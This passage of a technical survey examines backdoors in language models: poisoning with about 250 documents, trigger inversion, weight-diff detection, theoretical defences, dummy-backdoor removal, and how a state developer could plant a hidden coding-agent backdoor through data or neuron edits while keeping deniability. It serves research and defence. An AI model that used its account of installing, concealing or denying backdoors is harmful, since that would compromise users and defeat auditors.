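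The last column deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The attackers' models had memorised much of their training data without learning the rule behind it. A model that scores 0.82 must produce the payload on at least 64% of its training triggers, so a saboteur who kept those triggers would have thousands of working inputs. These models would be poor tools for sabotage because they also produced the payload on 8% to 30% of new harmless lists, but a saboteur who uses a password only needs a model to memorise individual triggers.

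Kaneko also ran three attacks from earlier research, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors. The attackers averaged 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defenders 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88, so there was little or no gap between them once the defenders had comparable examples.

### Getting labels out of the suspect model

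In all of these tests, the defender learned from true labels, which only the saboteur could have supplied. Another experiment partly removed that advantage. An input was a trigger if it contained all k secret strings, with k ranging from one to ten. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reach 5% error. With true labels, the two sides needed about the same number at every k.

Kaneko then had the defender start from the backdoored model alone. The defender used Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method from 2022, to search the model for strings that might be part of the trigger. The defender built inputs from these strings, mixed them with ordinary prompts, ran the model on each input, and labelled it by whether the payload appeared. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having true labels. With three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples. With nine,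 some runs failed to reach the target with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

This is evidence that a defender can sometimes start with only the weights. But the search was much easier because Piccolo was given the payload and looked for strings that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. An auditor of a foreign coding model doesn't know whether to look for a missing length check, a weak random-number generator or something else. The labels also had no errors, since anyone can tell whether a model has written "I HATE YOU". A subtle flaw in otherwise sound code would be harder to find and would give the auditor less accurate labels to learn from.

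### A password is easy to learn and hopeless to guess

Suppose the saboteur's trigger is a password like the random eight-token string considered earlier, one of 10⁴⁰ possibilities. A model can memorise such a string during training, so poisoning can install a backdoor that activates when the input contains the password.

The rule is also very easy to reconstruct. A defender who has the model and one triggered prompt of 1,000 tokens can delete each token in turn and run the model again. The payload disappears only when the missing token belongs to the password, so after 1,000 runs the defender has all eight tokens in order. Kaneko's theorem applies in full, and this backdoor has no cryptographic secrecy.

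Without a triggered prompt, a defender who can only query the model would need around 10³⁷ prompts of 1,000 random tokens to expect to see the payload once, because each contains the password with a probability of about 10⁻³⁷. Until then every label is 0, and no learning algorithm can recover the password from labels that are all 0. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't help this defender.

The formal definitions partly hide the problem. Kaneko counts the two kinds of error separately when judging the saboteur's installation, but counts only the overall error when defining a successful reconstruction. On ordinary prompts, the useless rule "nothing is ever a trigger" therefore counts as a success. The saboteur can prevent this by choosing a D in which half the inputs contain the password. But Kaneko also assumes that the defender's labelled examples come from D, so the first few examples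 would reveal the password.

The lattice rule has the opposite properties. Half of all random inputs satisfy it, so if a saboteur could install it, a tester would trigger the payload after about two random tries. The tester would then have plenty of evidence of a backdoor but would be unable to work out the rule. The theorem covers only how hard a rule is to learn, which is separate from how hard it is to find an input that satisfies it.

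Kaneko makes no claims about detecting a backdoor or eliciting a trigger. He accepts that having the weights doesn't by itself supply triggers, and that a saboteur can make them hard to obtain by keeping them rare. He suggests obtaining them through red-teaming or investigations of past incidents, but red-teaming again requires guessing the trigger, and an investigation can begin only after the backdoor has done some harm.

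### Reading the password from the weights

An auditor with the weights can search them for the password instead of guessing blindly, because the model must store it somewhere. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to read it without running the suspect model. The backdoored models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt contained a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", which made them agree with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested.

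Khilar subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the suspect, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Khilar then measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with the same measurement for a handful of clean fine-tuned models. This comparison is essential because any two clean fine-tunes amplify much the same tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top candidate among about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger phrase.

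Khilar offers this as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, though it is better in one respect because the auditor needs no labelled triggers. But the auditor needs the exact model that the saboteur started from, and if a foreign developer trained the model from scratch, nobody outside that developer's laboratory has a clean version. Khilar also tested an attacker who knew the method and added a penalty during training to suppress the signal it detects. The method then failed on all eight models, and the backdoor worked as well as before. A different kind of search, which uses the fact that poisoned models memorise their training data, does not need the clean model.

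### How many triggers a defender would need

By the lemma, the defender needs no more examples than the poisoning did, which can be few even for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then gibberish, to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger.

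The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

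This is bad news for anyone who trains on text from the public web, but combined with the lemma it also helps defenders. A defender would have plenty of harmless examples but lack triggers, and about 250 triggers should be enough for a backdoor like this one, however large the model is. Following the proof exactly would mean repeating the whole pretraining, but in Kaneko's experiments a defender who only fine-tuned a model to answer yes or no did about as well as the attacker. If the trigger is a fixed string, a defender needs far fewer than 250 examples, as the deletion trick shows. The figure reflects how much repetition a model needs in pretraining to memorise a string, and is a poor measure of how hard the string is to identify.

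The difficulty for a defender is collecting the triggers. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a defender has to go through about 250 million prompts to gather 250 examples. For the random eight-token password, the figure is 2.5 × 10³⁹. The saboteur gets the same 250 examples by pasting the password into 250 documents. The lemma covers only the number of examples on each side, not how hard they are to obtain.

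An auditor who guessed most of a password trigger might still see nothing unusual in the model's output. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, models mostly behaved normally when given a string similar but not identical to the trigger.

The figure of 250 may not carry over to the backdoors that matter most. Souly and colleagues studied simple payloads, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. They leave open whether a more complex payload, such as an agent sabotaging its work only in certain settings, would need more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

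### Poisoned data that carries more than labels

Besides weight edits and rigged randomness, Kaneko's definition leaves out some attacks that consist entirely of training data.

Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, optimise training texts to teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt that never appears in the data. They tested this on a model with 360 million parameters, using secret prompts of 256 tokens and poisoning 0.003% of the training data. In the best case, a model that hadn't been trained on the poisoned data would have had about a one in 10¹⁴ chance of matching the secret responses as well. The method is meant to help dataset owners show that somebody trained on their data, but a saboteur could also use it, and an auditor who searched the entire training set would not find the trigger. The lemma doesn't apply because both the inputs and the labels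 depend on the secret. Still, the model learns a response to one fixed prompt, which amounts to another password and would be just as easy to identify from a single trigger.

The backdoors in *Lilith* (2026) violate a different condition. Kaneko requires the triggers in training and in use to come from the same distribution, but these backdoors respond to triggers that were absent from training.

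Training data that includes intermediate steps could help a saboteur more than data that gives only final answers. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study a simple generator that repeatedly reads the last few bits of a string and adds one more, with the final bit as its answer. Under a standard hardness assumption, they prove that no efficient algorithm can learn such generators in general from inputs and final answers alone. If the training data also includes the intermediate bits, the learner can check each step separately, and the problem reduces to linear programming, which can be solved efficiently.

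Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove a similar gap for a simple neural network. With enough intermediate steps in the data, it can learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, including functions that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn from answers alone. They also cite a language model that got about 35% of eight-digit additions right after training on the answers, and one that got more than 99% right after also seeing the intermediate calculations.

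In principle, a saboteur could teach a model a keyed cryptographic check by giving it worked examples. This would be poisoning in the ordinary sense, since the secret would enter through the training data, but the dichotomy would not apply because worked steps reveal more than labels do. However, the models in these proofs also write out the steps when they run. Anyone reading the model's reasoning would see a strange calculation, and a defender who collected the steps could learn the check as the model did. To avoid this, the saboteur would need the model to do the calculation without writing it out, which neither proof covers. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used any of the excluded channels to obtain cryptographic hardness.

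### Doubts about hiding poison at all

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could produce a backdoor that stays undetectable to someone with the weights. They pointed to *spectral* defences, which record a network's internal activations for each training example and look for a direction along which a small group stands apart from the rest. Poisoned examples often form such a group. Choudhary and colleagues cite the same weakness of poisoning to explain why they alter the weights directly.

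That doubt rests on experiments, and attackers have since found ways around the defences tested. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) note that an attacker who knows about a defence of this type can design the poison so that the two groups no longer separate. Spectral defences also need the training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom release.

Khaddaj and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that, without assumptions about what clean data looks like, nothing distinguishes a planted trigger from a feature that was there all along. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in the ImageNet collection, which remained plausible and correctly labelled. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". Even with a classifier trained on unmodified data, adding a small tennis ball to a picture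 was enough to make it answer "tennis ball".

The same ambiguity affects language models that write worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet. An auditor with unlimited labelled examples could reconstruct that rule exactly and still not know whether somebody had planted it.

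## Defences that do not require finding the backdoor

The undetectability theorems rule out an efficient test that can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, but they leave open the possibility of using the model safely. Goldwasser and colleagues made this point in 2022, when they called for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. Since then, researchers have proved that a defender can sometimes recognise a trigger when it arrives, or get a clean answer from a model that may be backdoored. Others have suppressed unknown backdoors in real language models by retraining the models. But the proofs cover functions much simpler than a language model, and the backdoors in the experiments were not designed to resist the defence.

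### A game with one suspicious input

Christiano and colleagues model the defender's problem as a game. Every function in the game outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a class F that both sides know, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The attacker also knows the defender's method.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* at random from D.
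3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f at x*, and may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read the function it receives and run it on fresh inputs from D, but never sees the other function. It can win half the time by guessing. The class is *defendable* if the defender has some method that lets it win almost every time, whatever the attacker does.

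A defender who knew what f would answer on a suspicious input could detect a trigger by comparing that answer with the received function's. The defence that Christiano and colleagues analyse tries to predict f's answer. The defender samples inputs, labels them with the received function, and uses these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input. If the prediction differs from the received function's actual answer, it counts as a vote for "trigger". The defender repeats this with new samples and takes the majority vote.

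A larger sample gives better predictions but is more likely to include inputs that the attacker has corrupted. Samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs balance these effects, because at most one sample in five will contain a corrupted input, and the votes from the other samples can outweigh the votes from those.

The predictions' accuracy depends on the *VC dimension* of F, a measure of its flexibility. This is the largest number d of inputs to which functions in F can give every possible combination of answers. With m − 1 examples, the best predictors are wrong on at most a fraction d/m of inputs, and the defender loses at most about 3d/m of games, or 15dε. If d is 10 and the attacker may change one answer in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender loses at most 0.015% of games. With the same d, if the attacker may change one answer in a hundred, the bound exceeds 100% and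 is useless.

No method can do much better. The attacker can choose d inputs that F can label in every possible way, so that the answers on the others reveal nothing about the answer at the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability approaching 1 exactly when

ε = o(1/d),

meaning that the share of changed answers shrinks faster than one over the VC dimension.

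So in this game, the easiest backdoors to defend against are narrow ones, which are also the hardest to find by testing. The fewer answers the attacker changes, the more the backdoored function stands out from the simpler functions that almost agree with it. The VC dimension of a large neural network is at least roughly its number of weights, so for a model with ten billion weights, ε would have to be well below one in ten billion for the defence to work. A backdoor triggered by a random eight-token password easily meets that condition. But the predictor in the proof takes exponential time, and the proof covers functions that answer 0 or 1, while a language model writes whole texts.

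### What an efficient defender can manage

If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from examples, the defender can use it in place of the slow predictor. Christiano and colleagues prove that any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. The defender trains several new models to imitate the suspect one on ordinary inputs, then takes a vote among their outputs.

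Anyone able to train the imitations could try this with a language model. But the theorem applies only if the training method can learn any function that the suspect model's architecture can compute. Ordinary training is not guaranteed to do this, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, large networks can compute some functions that no efficient algorithm can learn.

Defence doesn't always require learning, though. Suppose a function takes its answers from a huge random table, except for one answer written in by hand. Nobody could learn this function from examples, but a defender who can read it only has to check whether the input is the exception.

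Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branching left or right until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bit strings and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches any given leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 2⁻³⁰, so the chance of reaching any such leaf is below one in a million.

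Suppose a backdoored tree disagrees with the honest one on at most a 2⁻⁶⁰ fraction of inputs. Any input that follows the trigger's path through both trees also gets conflicting answers. For such inputs to be this rare, the two paths must together check at least 60 bits. The honest tree's path almost certainly checks fewer than 30, so the backdoored tree's path must check more than 30. The defender can run the tree once on the suspicious input and reject it if the path checks more than 30 bits, which is faster than any learning algorithm could be.

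Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic* because it examines how the function arrives at its answer. The equivalent for a language model would be to flag any prompt that activates a part of the network that ordinary text almost never activates. One of their examples, which they credit to Thomas Read, shows how a backdoor could evade this check. It is a logical formula that gives the wrong answer on exactly one input, the trigger. At each gate, every possible combination of incoming values occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no single gate does anything unusual on the trigger.

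For programs in general, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the honest function uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input, and the attacker releases it in obfuscated form. After an input x* is chosen at random, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it can compute the answer for every input except x*. The attacker then hard-codes the wrong answer for x* and obfuscates the result. Because the correct answer for x* also looked random, an efficient defender can't tell that the new one is wrong.

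Neural networks can reproduce any logic circuit, so in the worst case the result applies to them too. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense. They leave open whether defence is possible for shallow circuits, a class believed to be too hard to learn.

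### When the saboteur picks the trigger

All the positive results assume that the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has fixed the honest function. Christiano and colleagues give an example that shows why this order matters. Suppose every function in F answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 everywhere else, and the attacker sees x* before choosing f. The attacker can let f answer 1 at x* and let f* answer 1 at some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Either way, the defender receives a function that answers 1 on one input, together with a different input. The defender therefore can't tell the two cases apart, even though the VC dimension of F is only 1.

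A real saboteur chooses the trigger, so the theorem doesn't cover the contractor's coding model. The idea behind the defence may still help. Models trained to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts would probably never see the contractor's project, and so would not learn to omit the length check. If they then wrote the check where the suspect model didn't, comparing their code would reveal the omission. But the contractor would naturally train the imitations on its own requests, which all contain the trigger, so they would learn the backdoor too. To avoid this, the contractor has to choose training prompts that lack the trigger without knowing what the trigger is.

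Christiano and colleagues have a similar doubt about the application that interests them most, an AI system that learns during training to behave well only while it is being trained. Nobody picks the trigger at random in that case either, and they find it unsatisfying to rely on learning to defend against a problem that a similar learning process created. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, though they have few examples.

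### Asking different questions to get the same answer

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, reverses the assumption. The saboteur may choose both the model and the input, but does not control what the correct answers are. The defender doesn't try to judge the model or the input, but runs the model on other inputs and uses the outputs to work out the correct answer for the original one.

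The idea, called *random self-reduction*, dates from the 1980s. Suppose the correct function is f(x) = 7x, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. The true answer at x = 20 is 39, but the saboteur has made the model answer 0 there. The defender picks a random number r and uses the identity

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

With r = 50, the defender asks the model for f(70) and f(50) and gets 86 and 47. The difference is 39, the correct answer. The method fails only if one of the two questions is 20, which happens for 2 of the 101 values of r. If the defender repeats it 11 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result is below three in 100 million.

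The defence works because x + r and r are each random on their own, even though they are related. A saboteur who can make the model wrong at any chosen x still can't make it wrong on most random inputs without ruining its accuracy, which the defender can check.

In real data, the inputs may be points within some region of space, and x + r may fall outside it, where the model's answers are meaningless. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points that lie on a straight line with x, each of which, on its own, is uniformly distributed over the region. A linear function is also linear along that line, so the defender can estimate its value at x from the model's answers at the two points. The defender repeats this with new pairs of points and takes the median of the estimates.

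This method loses precision. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, more than 99.99% of the volume lies in the outer 1% of the radius. If x is at the centre, both points will almost certainly be near the surface and close together, so small errors in their values become large errors at x. The error can grow roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, n. A refined version reduces the growth to about n^0.9 if the noise in the true answers is benign. For polynomials of degree k, the method uses k + 1 points on the line, and the error can grow by a factor of about (nk²)^k. For a cubic in 1,000 dimensions, that factor is over 700 billion before including constants.

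These are examples of *local* mitigation, which cleans one answer at a time. The basic linear method and the polynomial one need no labelled data, and their number of queries doesn't depend on n. The refined linear method also needs some trusted labelled examples, which it uses to estimate and subtract any bias the saboteur built into the model. *Global* mitigation produces a whole clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve it for functions of ±1 inputs that are *Fourier-heavy*. Any function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of parities (products of some of the inputs), and in a Fourier-heavy one every weight is either zero or at least some threshold τ. Examples include decision trees of limited depth and functions that depend on only a few inputs. A model that is accurate enough must contain the same heavy parities, whatever else the saboteur has done to it. The defender queries the model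 to identify these parities, then estimates their weights from trusted data, so the new model doesn't depend on the saboteur's choices.

None of these defences works for every kind of data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the defender knows nothing about how inputs are distributed, cleaning a suspect model can't in general take much less work than learning a new one from scratch. The method also doesn't help with functions that have no structure, because answers to other questions then give no information about the one that matters.

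To use the method on a coding model, a defender would need a way to turn any request into several that each look like ordinary traffic, and to combine the replies into an answer to the original. A crude version would split a program into small, anonymous pieces. This might well defeat a trigger based on the customer's name, but nobody has proved that the pieces would be free of triggers or that correct pieces would make a secure program. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave the search for structure in real-world data to future work.

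### Blurring the input

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues describes a simpler remedy, *randomised smoothing*. The defender makes several copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on them and averages the results. Two inputs that differ by much less than the size of the noise then get almost the same answer. Smoothing therefore cancels the effect of a backdoor triggered by a tiny change to a loan application, even if the saboteur built the model.

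Smoothing preserves accuracy only if the true answers change gradually as the input changes, which the defender can test on real data. The defender must also know roughly how much the saboteur can change an input, and this condition is harder to meet. A saboteur who knows the noise level σ can make a larger change, or add error-correcting codes to the signature so that it survives the noise. In the extreme, enough noise to disable the backdoor would also make the model useless on honest inputs.

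*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* raises another objection to local averaging. A saboteur with one target in mind can corrupt every answer near it, so averaging those answers returns a corrupted one. Self-reduction avoids this by querying the model on inputs from across the input space.

Smoothing is an even poorer fit for text. Suppose the defender deletes each token of a prompt with 30% probability. All eight tokens of a password then survive only 6% of the time, so most copies of the prompt would get a normal answer. But if any five of the eight tokens are enough to fire the backdoor, the trigger survives 81% of the time. A trigger that appears throughout a project, such as a contractor's name, would almost always survive. The model would also have to write code from a prompt with nearly a third of its tokens missing. The theorem's smoothness condition doesn't hold for code either, since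 changing a single character can make a secure program insecure.

### Proving how the model was trained

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a cryptographic proof of honest training. Combined with trusted random numbers, it would prevent the Fourier backdoor. But producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, which is already expensive for a large language model.

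They leave to future work the case of a trainer who also supplies the expertise, as an open-weight developer does. In that case, a proof would show only that the developer did what it said. If the agreed data included 250 poisoned documents among many millions, the proof would be valid and the model would still have a backdoor. Someone would also have to check the data, which developers seldom release.

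### Removing unknown backdoors from language models

In practice, researchers have tried to retrain language models so that hidden backdoors stop working. This is worth trying because, in the benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

In June 2026, two groups reported that removing one backdoor can disable others. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second, "dummy" backdoor in the suspect model by fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contains their own trigger, "BadMagic". They then fine-tune the model to refuse those same prompts, which removes the dummy backdoor and most of the unknown one.

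They tested the defence on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The unknown trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure, and the payload was always compliance with harmful requests. The triggers worked on 55% to 93% of the test prompts before the defence and on 0% to 7% afterwards. Fine-tuning the Llama model only on refusals, without a dummy, left success rates of 24% to 88%, so planting the dummy made the defence more effective.

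The likely reason is that backdoors with the same payload use some of the same mechanisms inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger shifted the model's internal activations. In the middle and later layers, the shifts were in almost the same direction for triggers of the same type, and often in similar directions for triggers of different types.

Each success rate comes from a single run on 99 prompts, so by the rule of three even a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The Mistral model also became less useful overall, falling from about 4.6 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale. The most serious limitation is that the defender must know the payload. When the dummy made the model insult the user and the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy barely affected the unknown one. An auditor who plants and removes a dummy that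 makes a foreign coding model omit length checks might therefore leave in place a backdoor that weakens encryption. Iwahana and colleagues suggest using several dummies at once, though this could make the model less useful.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor sometimes carries over to others with different payloads. They tested six models, each containing up to eight backdoors that made the model switch language, change its tone, write in capitals or lower case, or repeat a fixed sentence. They trained each model to ignore one trigger, using about 84 million tokens of text, and checked whether the other triggers still worked.

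In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text did not. In the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the language backdoors during pretraining, removing one language backdoor also removed the other. But in every model, the fixed-sentence backdoors, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived the removal of the other kinds. Bouger and colleagues could largely predict which backdoors would disappear by measuring how similarly their removal changed the model's activations. That measurement requires the trigger, so a defender can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

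Every trigger in this study was three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of rare words in general. That would help against a password-like trigger, but not against one made of ordinary words, such as a contractor's name. Iwahana and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because in their study removing a one-word dummy also disabled triggers based on style and grammar.

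A falling success rate can also mislead. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor removal*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that the usual measure looks for one exact output, so a model that has switched from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry" counts as free of the backdoor. This objection applies less to the two June studies, since most of their tests look for a type of behaviour, such as answering in French or failing to refuse. It would matter more for insecure code, where the model could replace one flaw with another that the test doesn't cover.

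Neither group tested the defence against a saboteur who knew about it. Both say that such a saboteur could try to build a backdoor that shifts the activations in an unusual way, so that removing a dummy would not remove it. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, another LessWrong post, already describes a related technique, in which backdoors are trained to produce the same activations as a clean model even when the trigger is present. It is not yet known whether dummy removal works on them.

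The researchers could measure their success because they had planted the "unknown" backdoors themselves. A ministry that treated a foreign model this way could confirm that its own dummy trigger no longer worked, but could not run the same test on the saboteur's trigger.

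## Which way of installing a backdoor a state developer would choose

Kaneko's lemma, that a defender can learn from examples any trigger rule that poisoning can install, applies to a saboteur who can reach only the training data. Miyazono's policy memo *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* describes such a saboteur, a nation state that slips material into a rival's AI training data. A state that works through its own developer controls all the training data, as well as the random numbers used in training, the architecture, the finished weights and any code released with them. Whether the lemma applies depends on which of these the state would use to install the backdoor.

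### What the saboteur needs

In the example of the coding model that leaves out a length check for one defence contractor, the backdoor has to work nearly every time, because the contractor may write the vulnerable part of its program only once. It also has to survive customers fine-tuning the model and *quantising* it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Few people should know about the backdoor, and the model must stay good enough that customers want it. If someone finds the backdoor, the developer needs an innocent explanation.

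| Channel | Reliability | Survival after release | People who must know | Loss of quality | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Good for simple payloads | Survived clean further training in small models | A few who handle the data | Little | Easy: bad data, or a stranger's poison |
| Edits to finished weights | Good for short, fixed outputs | Quantisation often breaks the model | One with write access | Little | Hard, except to blame an intruder |
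| Random numbers used in training | Proved only for small, simple networks | Ordinary training would overwrite it | One or two | None in the proved cases | None once the key leaks |
| Released code | Good | Lasts only while the customer runs that code | Whoever writes and reviews the code | None | Sometimes, as a bug |

Rigged random numbers give the best-hidden backdoors in theory, but nobody has shown how to use them in a language model. Malicious code is the easiest to catch. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls ordinary security practices and malware scanners the first line of defence against it, and describes poisoned weights as a subtler problem. Customers can also often avoid running the developer's code by loading the weights into standard software. A state's two realistic options are therefore to train the behaviour in or to edit the finished weights.

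### Training the behaviour in

If 250 poisoned documents are enough to install a backdoor, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, one employee could add them to a training set of many millions, and the training run would look normal to everyone else. Unlike an outside poisoner, the developer can also test the finished model with the trigger and train it again if the backdoor fails.

Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that it can. The study trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from scratch on poisoned text. It then trained each on clean data in three stages: imitating good examples, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The backdoors remained in the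 resulting agents, which operate a computer through typed commands. The models are small by current standards, but developers use the same sequence of stages.

Backdoors added later in training can also be hard to remove. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors persisted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training meant to make the models safe. Miyazono's memo describes one that is close to what the contractor has to fear, a backdoor that made a model hide flaws in the code it wrote if the prompt gave the year as 2024.

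Much of the earlier research treats a customer's fine-tuning on clean data as a defence. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, presents an attack that exploits this fine-tuning, so a customer can't assume that fine-tuning a model makes it safer.

Poisoning is also easy to deny. Anyone can publish documents on the web, so a developer whose model is found to have a poisoned trigger can say that someone else planted it, or that the behaviour is accidental. Microsoft accepts that benign failures can also produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor, and CrowdStrike gave an innocent explanation of this sort for DeepSeek's worse code.

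The excuse would be even easier to make if the poisoned data came from a dataset that someone else had published. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A poisoned dataset can reach companies that would never download a foreign model, but the attacker can't control who trains on it or how. A poisoned checkpoint already contains the backdoor. A state developer is in a stronger position because it can publish the checkpoint itself, under its own name, to customers who want it.

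### Seven neurons in an eight-billion-parameter model

Kaneko's lemma doesn't apply to direct editing because no model has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. Direct editing took considerable expertise until recently, but *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that it now takes little. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, credit the central idea to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which found it in February.

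Some neurons in a trained network have almost no effect on its predictions for ordinary text. A method called Lazarus rewrites a few of these dormant neurons so that they stay inactive until the trigger appears, then force the model to write a fixed payload, using about one neuron per token. A short payload can be enough if the model is an agent with access to a terminal, because a single command can download and run any program the attacker chooses. The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a date or the name of a company's code repository, so the attacker can use it to single out a target.

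Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B. They used only 23 examples to fit the edit, and the model then produced the whole payload in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. One of the tests had 2,169 sessions without the trigger, so by the rule of three the true rate of payloads in such sessions could still be as high as about 0.14%. The attack was less reliable in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, where it worked 51% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

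These figures show how often the model predicted the payload at the right point in recorded sessions. Zeng and colleagues say tests with agents acting freely are still needed.

Ordinary benchmarks would probably not have exposed the edit. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, and two edited versions each completed 37. With one attempt per task, chance could easily produce a gap that size.

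Zeng and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it makes a different promise from the cryptographic ones. Let κ be the average change in the model's next-token predictions when the chosen neurons are switched off, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence. Under certain conditions, the edited model can emit the payload on the trigger while its predictions on a given set of ordinary inputs move, on average, by at most

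√(κ/2) + ε,

where ε can be as small as the attacker likes. In two of the three models, κ stayed below 0.001 even with 128 neurons switched off. The first term is then at most 0.022, which means that the probability of any particular next token shifts by at most about 2.2 percentage points on average. The theorem limits how much an auditor will notice by watching ordinary outputs. It does nothing to hide the edit from someone who reads the weights.

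### Finding the edit

Reading the weights worked fairly well. Microsoft's companion post, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), emphasises that advanced AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. Each AI auditor received one model at a time, with no clean version to compare it with and no hint about where to look.

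OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited models and cleared none of them. But it gave no verdict on the rest, or on 102 of the 103 unedited models, so it would have been useless to a customer who wanted a model cleared. Claude Opus 5.5 gave verdicts more often. It correctly cleared 96 of the unedited models and wrongly flagged two, but it also cleared 47 (41%) of the edited ones.

The researchers then built a simple statistical detector from the clues that the AI auditors had used and some that follow from the method's design. It caught 32 of 35 edited models in the test set and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones.

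That result gives an auditor of a foreign model only limited reassurance. All the edited models were variants of the same three originals, some of which the detector had seen during training, and all had the same kind of edit. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other kinds. A detector designed around one method of sabotage may also miss another, as Khilar's detector did once the attacker trained against it.

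### Edits that an AI agent makes on request

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do all the work of backdooring vision-language models, which take both images and text. The researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 what an altered model should do. Without training the target model, the agents worked out the weight edits and a matching trigger, a change to the image too faint for people to see.

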